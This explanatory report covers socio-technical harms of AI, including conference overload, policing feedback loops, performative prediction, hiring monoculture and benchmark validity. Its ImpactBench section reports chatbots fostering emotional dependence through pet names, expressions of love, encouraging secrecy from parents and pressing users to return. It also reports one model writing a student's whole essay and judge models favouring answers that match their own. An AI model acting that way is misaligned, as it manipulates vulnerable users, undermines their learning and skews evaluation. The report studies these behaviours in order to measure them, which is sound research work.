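# Socio-technical harms of AI and the difficulty of measuring them

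## What a socio-technical harm is

A socio-technical harm arises from the interaction of an AI system with people, institutions and social practices, and nobody can find it by examining the system alone. Researchers use the term for effects as varied as unequal access to jobs, falling trust in the news and overloaded public bodies. Developers do most of their safety testing before they release a model, but these harms appear later, in the settings where people use it.

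A recent case comes from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 held 1,665 papers just after the deadline of 2 November 2026. The 99 researchers on the selection committee had expected a rise. They write in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that advance or even solve important open problems, and that authors no longer need to understand the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

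The strain in that account could occur without the models or the authors being at fault. The models may have produced correct proofs, and the authors may have followed the rules, which allow AI use if authors disclose it. Some of the additional papers may be real advances. The strain arises because AI has made papers easy to write, while refereeing them takes as much work as before, a mismatch that the editors of the blog Proofs and Prompts describe in their note above Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026). The committee fears that it won't be able to discuss so many papers properly, and that speakers at the conference won't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

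Other conferences are under similar pressure. By the committee's figures, submissions rose in a year by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. ICLR now accepts at most 20 papers from any author, and only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field.

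### How much of the rise AI caused

Working out how much of the rise in STOC submissions AI caused requires knowing how many papers the conference would have received in 2026 without these tools. That number is a counterfactual, which can't be observed, and anyone estimating an AI system's effect has to estimate one.

The simplest candidate is the previous year's figure, which would put the number of papers due to AI at about 865. Using it assumes that nothing else changed, but other things did. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, no author may appear on more than five submissions, authors must give their names and post their papers publicly, and each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. These rules probably reduced the number of submissions. The 2027 meeting is also part of a larger joint event, which may have attracted some papers. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, any paper without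 a video by 16 November is considered withdrawn, so the count is provisional.

The rules also complicate measurement, because the committee adopted them in response to AI. Without AI, there would have been neither the tools nor the rules, so the total effect of AI includes whatever the rules deterred. The effect of the tools alone on authors is different, and measuring it requires a comparison with a world that has the same rules but no tools. SODA and ITCS don't show what would have happened in either world, because their authors had the same tools.

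Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three repositories. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first such abstract. To estimate what adopters would have produced without AI, they compared them with similar authors who showed no sign of using it. After adoption, output was higher by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law).

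The weak point is the date of adoption, which is set by an author's first flagged paper. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this rule produces an apparent rise in productivity even where AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability *p*. A month with *n* papers then contains at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so months with more papers are more likely to contain a flag. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers. If papers arrive at random at a steady rate, ordinary later months look 1/(1 − *p*) times as productive as that month. With *p* at 0.3, the illusory gain is 43%.

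Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the study on the arXiv data. The average rise after "adoption" was 0.36 on a logarithmic scale with the AI detector, 0.37 when they instead flagged abstracts containing an everyday word such as "data" or "find", and 0.30 when they flagged papers at random. The method gave a rise of 0.11 even for a period before ChatGPT existed.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They sorted authors by their 2023 abstracts and compared the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which excluded the quiet month. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same procedure on pre-ChatGPT data gave roughly zero. A more cautious design, which put future adopters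 into the comparison group, left a difference of about 7%. The team acknowledges that none of these figures is causal, because scientists choose whether and when to take up AI, and those already becoming more productive may be more likely to do so. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, notes the same problem in a study of social and behavioural scientists that linked adoption with 15% more output in 2023 and 36% more in 2024.

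So there is still a positive association, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. It is also a poor guide to STOC, because the data end in June 2024, when models were far weaker, and because the panel that Renault and colleagues rebuilt includes only authors with at least four earlier papers, while part of the committee's worry is about newcomers to the field. The doubling at STOC came after two level years and alongside steep rises elsewhere, which makes AI the most likely main cause, but nobody has a defensible estimate of how much of the increase it caused.

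### Where the term comes from

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. Around 1950, researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London studied British pits that had switched to mechanised "longwall" working. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the best-known account in 1951. Under the older hand methods, a small group of men did the whole job of getting coal at their own stretch of the seam. The longwall method spread about forty men over three shifts and gave each shift one part of the cycle, so each shift had to deal with whatever the previous one left unfinished. Trist and Bamforth described low output, absenteeism and mutual blame. The machinery worked as intended, but the new division of labour had broken up the groups that used to handle the daily problems of underground work. The Tavistock researchers concluded that engineers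 and managers had to design the technical and social sides of a mine together, and came to call the whole a socio-technical system.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They also borrow a lesson from safety engineering. Specialists once checked each component of a plant separately and added up the results, but that approach fails where software and people interact freely, because the interaction can cause an accident even when every part works to specification.

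### Malfunction, misuse and the cases in between

A malfunction is a failure of the system at its own task. For example, one study found that speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An engineer can find that gap with the software and a set of recordings, without knowing how anyone uses the software. Misuse depends on a person's intention, as when someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent. The generator may be working perfectly. The harm at STOC involves no defect to repair and no culprit to stop, and it exists only because a limited number of referees must review the submissions.

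Many real cases fall into more than one of these categories. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly fell. If the person who made the picture meant to deceive, that was misuse. But the fall in share prices also depended on a platform that spread the picture, newsrooms that did not check it and traders who acted within minutes. The error gap in the speech recognisers is a malfunction, but if an employer runs job-application videos through them, the gap can lead to lost work for people who never chose the software.

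The three labels therefore describe causes, and one event can have several causes, each of which may need a different remedy. Better training data may close an error gap, and a filter may stop some abusive images, but neither would give STOC more referees.

### The main types

The most widely used classification is broader than the definition above. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types. They count as a harm any adverse experience that results from a system's operation in the world. They include many malfunctions and misuses because, they argue, social inequality affects who suffers from them.

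| Type | What it covers | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as facts of nature | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money | A recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above other people's |
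| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups, with alienation, extra effort or lost benefits as the result | Speakers change their accent or dialect so that a voice assistant understands them |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, technology-facilitated violence, damage to health and well-being, invasion of privacy | Maternity advertisements keep reaching a woman who has had a miscarriage |
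| Societal | Damage to shared information, culture, politics and civic life, the wider economy or the environment | Automated trading systems fail together and set off a "flash crash" |

Some of the types are better defined than others. The first three use terms already established in research on responsible machine learning. Shelby and colleagues developed the last two while sorting their codes, and these cover far more codes, with 66 in the interpersonal type and 68 in the societal one, compared with 10 for quality of service. They finished collecting sources in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, so the examples lean towards search engines, classifiers and recommendation systems.

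STOC's trouble is a societal harm, though it fits none of the sub-types exactly. The nearest, information harms, mainly covers false or malicious content, and a flood of correct papers is neither. Shelby and colleagues foresaw such gaps and warn that a fixed list can draw attention away from harms it omits. The trouble does fit their general description of societal harms, which people often feel indirectly and downstream, and which need not stem from any single incident or system error. Harm spread thinly in this way is called diffuse, and investigators have no single event to examine.

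### Three layers of evaluation

In this report, a *model* is the trained network itself, and a *system* is the model together with the product, the safeguards and the setting in which people use it. (Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" more narrowly, for a model with its fine-tuning and filters, ready to go into a product.) *Evaluation* is the systematic measurement of what a system does or what effects it has. A *benchmark* is an evaluation tool with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. In most evaluations, the evaluator picks a target such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures that, and judges the result against a standard of what is safe or fair enough. The choice of target and the final step are both value judgements.

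Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last, and use misinformation as their worked example.

Evaluations of a model's capability first test how readily it produces false statements. The TruthfulQA benchmark uses open questions to measure how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Other methods check a model's statements against Wikipedia or test whether a reliable source supports them. These scores go out of date when knowledge changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. More importantly, whether content is false is a poor measure of whether it can mislead. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead many people, and nobody believes a fake video of a cat scuba diving.

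The second layer, human interaction, concerns the people who encounter the model's output. Experimenters test whether people can tell synthetic material from real, and whether exposure to it changes what they believe. The results depend on who the people are, what they already think and how the product presents its content. Safeguards can also have effects that no test of the model would reveal. In studies of news labels, for example, marking some items as false led readers to trust the unlabeled items more.

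The third layer, **systemic impact**, concerns society at large, including whether trust in the media declines and whether AI-generated falsehoods spread through public sources of information. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks tied to the most capable general-purpose models.) These effects depend heavily on whether a country has fact-checkers and news organisations that people believe. Researchers can track trust across a population, or compare places with different access to a tool, as one team did when it measured activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Forecasts and pilot studies can give earlier hints, but researchers can measure the effects directly only after many people have used a system for some time, which is too late to guide the design of the model that caused them.

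Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, but a result at one layer does not determine the result at the next. For example, a fairly accurate model that people have stopped checking may do more damage than an error-prone one whose readers are sceptical and have good newspapers. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations cover only the first layer.

The same division applies to STOC. Whether a model can prove a theorem is a question of capability, and can often be tested with proof-checking software. Whether the authors understand the proof is a question of human interaction, and the compulsory video roughly measures this understanding. An author has to present it in person, and referees may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Whether peer review suffers is a systemic question. The committee has a count of submissions as evidence,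 but its decisions are not due until 1 February 2027.

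## Theory: how a working system can still do harm

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) develops a lesson from safety engineering that Weidinger and colleagues apply to AI, that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts works correctly. One of the book's main examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew to expect. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

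Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable parts would not have prevented it, because no part failed. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, because reliability is the probability that the valve meets its specification under given conditions. Whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Safety is therefore an emergent property, which exists only at the level of the whole system. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable when fired in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but far more dangerous in the mall.

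Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and counts people and organisations among the system's components. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a means of acting, an understanding of how the process works and a way to observe its current state. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, left the mooring wrongly believing that the car-deck doors were shut. In the AI cases below, the people in control also have trouble observing the process. Police see crime mainly where they patrol, a bank sees how borrowers behave under its own scores, and an employer sees its own rejections but not those of other employers.

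*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's framework to sort 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging AI systems against ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% how users interact with the output (a measure can fall into more than one category). Few cover interactions across the whole system.

### Five abstraction traps

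Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings, a practice they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of courts and labour markets, not of the software they use. They describe five traps and draw many of their examples from the risk scores that US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

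- The *framing* trap is to leave out part of the system that has to be fair. A developer may guarantee a limit on racial disparity, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the score only some of the time.
- The *portability* trap is to reuse a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. A score designed around the concerns of one court may be unfair in another.
- The *formalism* trap is to take a formula for the full meaning of fairness. Researchers turned a US guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, into a measure of bias, though in law it is only the first step of a longer inquiry.
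- The *ripple effect* trap is to ignore how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who regularly see a score for dangerousness may come to give less weight to rehabilitation.
- The *solutionism* trap is to skip the question of whether to build anything. A team that keeps improving a risk score may never ask whether the court would do better without one.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around the technical elements and at least one social element, such as the judges who will read the score. They don't ask designers to model all of society, because that would defeat the purpose of abstraction. Any guarantee of fairness holds only inside the boundary, and someone has to choose where to draw it. The traps are warnings drawn from experience, and designers can't use them to predict how a particular system will go wrong. Formal models can make such predictions, but they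 require stronger assumptions.

### Feedback: records that follow the patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. They reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for the crimes on record in area A, and black balls for those in area B. Each day has three steps:

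1. The police draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of that colour. An area's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of the records.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The police put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Any crime in the area the officer did not visit goes unrecorded that day. The model's other assumptions are favorable to the police, since the officer is unbiased and finds crime at its true rate.

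Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so each should get half of the patrols. In the urn model, the split instead settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. If it starts with one of each, every final split is equally likely. A few chance finds in one area lead to more visits there, which lead to more records, and the data never correct the imbalance.

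Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. A division by crime would send about 48% of patrols to A and 52% to B. In the model B eventually gets all of them, with probability 1. To see why, let *a* and *b* be the two crime rates, and *m* and *n* the numbers of red and black balls. The next recorded crime comes from A with probability

*am* / (*am* + *bn*).

If the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, A supplies 47.6% of new records, which is its correct share. But those records reduce A's share of the urn to below half, so A gets fewer visits. Once A has 40% of the balls, it supplies only 37.7% of new ones. A's share of new records is always lower than its current share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps falling.

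That result describes the very long run, and the drift is slow when the rates are this close. On the model's average path, the number of records from A would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B's share rose from 50% to 90%. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more. Runaway feedback comes much sooner if the gap is wider and old records expire, as they do in real software. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Dividing the police in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier area. In the simulation, that area's share moved towards 100% over 1,000 days.

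Checking the forecasts against new records would not reveal the problem. Once every patrol goes to B, every new record comes from B, just as the software predicted. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to patrols. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the police discard the records of 90% of the crimes that patrols find there and 10% of those they find in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates. In simulations, this correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without any change to the program, although its forecasts stayed noisy. The correction depends on police and residents recording crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't, and accept that the correction might then fail.

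### Performative prediction: forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police record but not how many crimes occur. A prediction can also change the events it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

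Their central device is the *distribution map*, written D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of a model. For each possible model, the map gives the data that would result from using it, such as who defaults when the bank sets interest rates by that model's scores. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single fixed source of data, whereas here every model comes with its own. Let L(φ, D(θ)) be the average error of model φ on the data that model θ produces. There are then two senses in which a model can be the best:

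- Model θ is *stable* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(θ)) for every other model φ. No alternative fits the data from θ better, so retraining on those data returns θ again.
- Model θ is *optimal* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(φ)) for every other model φ. Here each alternative faces the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to loans. Suppose that 70% of high-risk borrowers and 30% of low-risk ones would default if the bank's scores had no effect. Suppose also that each percentage point a score is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true default rate by 0.2 points. The bank trains a model on old data and predicts that 70% of the high-risk group will default. It sets interest rates accordingly, and 74% default. It retrains the model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The figures converge on 75%, the stable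 point, where the prediction matches the outcome.

An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes at that point would find the model perfectly calibrated, even though the scores themselves cause five of the 75 percentage points. The optimal model predicts 83% for the high-risk group, of whom about 77% default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated scores push both groups' default rates towards the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. Neither definition takes borrowers' interests into account.

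Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The error function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The error function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ.
- The distribution map has a sensitivity of at most ε, where ε is less than γ/β. Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The shift is an "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another.

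Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, that factor is less than one, so the models move closer together. In the loan example, every round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth of what it was.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if every driver follows a traffic forecast, a forecast of congestion empties the road, the next forecast is for a clear road, and the road fills again. Here a small change in the model causes a sudden jump in behaviour, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common in practice. Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the best model, because stability and optimality do not imply each other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

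### Shared models: the same mistake everywhere

Harm can also arise because many organisations make the same sensible choice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, which they call monoculture by analogy with farming. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can either use its own recruiters, whose ranking contains errors but is independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking from a common vendor, which supplies the same ranking to both firms.

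Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the recruiters', at which both firms make worse hires on average when they both use the algorithm than when neither does. At that level, each firm still does best to buy the ranking, whatever the other does. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on the same list, mistakes included, instead of getting a separate judgment from its own recruiters.

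The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because stronger candidates are then left over. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking. The loss is not inevitable, since a perfect algorithm would give the firms the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for others.

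These results concern the quality of firms' hires, whereas *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the effect on applicants. Suppose that 10,000 qualified people apply to three employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, each applicant has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by all three, which amounts to about 80 people. If all three employers use one model with the same criteria, they reject the same 2,000 people.

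| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if employers share one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,120 | 8,000 |
| One | 3,840 | 0 |
| Two | 960 | 0 |
| Three | 80 | 2,000 |

In either case, an auditor at any one of these employers would find 2,000 wrongful rejections, and the total across all three would be 6,000. Only the distribution among applicants differs, and an auditor would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next to see it. Bommasani and colleagues measure the concentration by dividing the observed share of applicants rejected by every employer by the share that independent errors would produce. Here the ratio is 2,000 to 80, or 25.

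They tested the idea by training simple models for several prediction tasks on US census data and German credit records. They trained the models for different tasks either on data from the same people or on separate samples of the same population. Sharing the data generally raised the number of people whom every model got wrong, even though error rates were almost identical either way. In the census data, the effect appeared for individuals but hardly at all for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

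Sharing a large pre-trained model gave less consistent results. In image tasks, models trained from scratch were more likely to fail the same individuals than models that shared a common base. The team had predicted the reverse. The result suggests that a common supplier does not by itself produce common errors.

### Is monoculture worse than what it replaces?

Human recruiters never decided independently of one another, so independence is only a convenient benchmark. Bommasani and colleagues point out that managers often agree because they need the same skills or hold the same prejudices. Human bias does vary between firms, though. In one study they cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may therefore be treated fairly at another. The harm from a shared model is the number of people it shuts out beyond those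 recruiters would have shut out anyway, so a comparison with 80 people exaggerates the harm.

Applicants rejected by every screening tool may also still find work. In the example, 8,000 people pass all three screens, but each can take only one job, so employers with unfilled vacancies may go back to people they first turned down. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find work and those with several offers have more choice. Applicants whom every employer ranks last gain little from this.

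*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and doubts that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion at all. It also considers how much control people have over their prospects. A single algorithm may make it harder for people to work towards a better result and easier to game the system without becoming better candidates. The paper concludes that such considerations favour a single algorithm in some respects and a variety of algorithms in others.

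### Tests on language models

Buying from different AI companies may not protect employers from monoculture. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the larger one, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

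The overlap can also distort evaluation. Many researchers use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

A simulation of hiring used real résumés and job descriptions, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. With 20 firms ranking people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Much of that gap may be legitimate, since all the firms were filling the same job and weak candidates should rank low everywhere. If all 20 firms had used the same flawless ranking, 75% of applicants would have had no interview. The simulation shows that different language models agree far more than they would by chance, but it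 doesn't show how many of the 20% were wrongly rejected.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) came closer to distinguishing agreement for good reasons from agreement due to shared prejudice. They gave ten models from ten developers a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which one to interview. They changed one candidate's name and graduation dates to vary the apparent race, gender and age, while keeping the qualifications fixed. They also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

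After post-training, the models were better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job. They also agreed with each other more, and the share of candidates rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increased agreement to qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely than their earlier versions to choose older candidates, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of candidates rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. For one family of models, the researchers could trace the change to a single stage of training, which had also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications.

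Both teams tested models, and neither observed employers using them. Bone and colleagues used open models small enough to run on a single chip, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, and a forced choice between two profiles is much simpler than real recruitment. Their results make it hard to assume that buying from different suppliers will keep errors independent, but they don't measure how many people have lost work as a result.

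### From possibility to size

The formal models show that a system can do serious harm even when every part meets its specification. Testing the parts doesn't reveal the harm, because the policing forecasts match the records, the bank's scores match the defaults, and each employer's error rate stays at 20%. The size of the harm depends on facts about the world that the theory takes as given, and small changes in those facts can change it greatly.

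For example, suppose that residents in the policing model also report crime, at its true rate, and that their reports carry half the weight in the data. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, area A ends up with 46.4% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 47.6%. Without the residents' reports, it would end up with none. In the loan example, the extra five percentage points of default follow from an assumed sensitivity of 0.2. To measure the actual sensitivity, a bank would have to charge similar borrowers different interest rates and see who repaid. For the three employers, the number of people shut out is probably between 80 and 2,000. Narrowing that range would require data on several firms' decisions about the same applicants, and evidence of how those firms chose before they had the software.

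## Tests run on the model: what a benchmark score can say about society

Testing the model itself is the easiest way to gather evidence about social harm. Researchers can put ten models through the same conversations before any of them reaches the public, score the replies and rank the results. Developers measure skill in mathematics this way, and researchers now build similar tests for flattery, bias and emotional manipulation. But a program can usually check the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas there is no set answer to check for damage to someone's friendships or judgement, which happens outside the test.

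### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have a similar difficulty when they measure democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should learn from their methods, and adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
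2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition. It names the observable things to count and explains how the counts combine.
3. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that does the counting, such as guidelines for human raters, a classifier or a scoring rule.
4. The *measurements* are the individual results.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good concept to examine at each level, because *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on it.

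In ordinary speech, dependence describes a person's condition. Someone who depends on a chatbot may turn to it before turning to friends, or feel anxious without it. People disagree about when such reliance becomes harmful, and a daily chat may do a housebound person good.

ImpactBench's definition lists fifteen things a chatbot might do. Three are desirable, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The other twelve are undesirable, and include using pet names, expressing love, claiming to understand the user as nobody else does, encouraging secrecy from parents and inviting the user to come back. This definition loses most of the concept's meaning because it describes the chatbot's behavior, when the concept was about the user. One person may come to depend on a reserved assistant that does none of the twelve, while another may not care that a chatbot calls them "darling" every day.

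To apply the definition, one language model simulates the user for up to six exchanges, and another labels the transcript yes or no for whether the behaviour occurred. A transcript with one pet name therefore gets the same label as one with twenty. Six exchanges are also too few to show a habit that takes months to form.

Each behaviour has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult user, so the ten models produce 60 conversations per behaviour. On average, the models avoided the twelve undesirable behaviours 35.0% of the time. This average weights all behaviours equally, so a pet name counts as much as secrecy from parents. The models avoided inviting the user back in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%). The score alone doesn't show whether the models nearly always press people to return or the judge counted polite offers of further help as invitations.

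Many benchmarks lack the second level, an explicit definition of what they measure. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Their designers went straight from a broad definition of a stereotype to an instrument that relied on crowdworkers. Those workers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so the scores mix their different answers. An explicit definition also lets people without technical training raise objections. If a list of demeaning language left out calling disabled people "inspirational", disabled people could point out the gap, but they would struggle to find it in a classifier's code.

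### Construct validity

The degree to which a measurement captures its concept is its *construct validity*. Since nobody can look up the true amount of dependence or stereotyping, researchers have to assemble indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, and these bear most on social harms:

- *Content validity* concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and whether the instrument follows the definition.
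- *Convergent* and *discriminant validity* concern other measures. A score should agree with sound measures of the same concept and differ from measures of other things. If a dependence score simply tracked how warm a model's tone was, it would be a measure of warmth.
- *Predictive validity* is the ability to predict something observable outside the test. For example, people who used a low-scoring model for two months might see less of their friends than people who used a high-scoring one.
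- *Consequential validity* covers the effects of measuring. A company might use a measure of demeaning text to filter its model's output, and so block replies to people who want help writing about their own experience of abuse.

Any claim about society rests on predictive validity, because a benchmark can do well on the first two kinds of validity and still be useless for forecasting harm. Few benchmark designers run even basic statistical tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, in which only 16.0% included any statistical test of their own properties and 21.7% did not define what they claimed to measure.

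Some researchers reply that existing tests work tolerably and that everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues answer that this is no longer good enough, because companies are putting the systems into more and more real settings. They think the amount of evidence needed to show that a test is valid isn't fixed, but should rise with the stakes.

### How ImpactBench works

ImpactBench is the work of the MIT Media Lab and partners at several other institutions, including the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley. They launched it in October 2026. It combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each describing one behaviour. A model passes a positive metric (there are 460) by showing a desirable behaviour, and a negative one (349) by avoiding an undesirable behaviour. The test has four steps:

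1. A language model drafts metrics from each source benchmark, and the team's experts revise them.
2. Another model writes three scenarios for each metric, with a teenage and an adult version of each.
3. A simulated user, with private instructions to provoke a failure, talks to the model under test.
4. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Running six versions of each of 809 metrics on ten models produced 48,540 conversations. In one, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper. The model first prompted the student for their own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations.

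| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Psychological | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Physical (including safety and finance) | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Social | 68.4% | 55.7% |
| Lowest sub-area: learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Highest sub-area: privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

Pass rates for showing desirable behaviour were fairly similar across the models, from 59.2% to 75.1%. Pass rates for avoiding undesirable behaviour varied much more, from 29.8% to 68.4%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that the two sets of metrics test different things, so comparing them doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful.

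Nineteen outside experts checked conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, or 0.667 after correcting for chance agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts agreed less with one another. On four metrics that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on between 44% and 73% of conversations, depending on the metric. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had supported a user's learning step by step, which is close to the area where the models scored worst. In 20 of 33 assessments, the experts thought the sample conversations tested the metric adequately.

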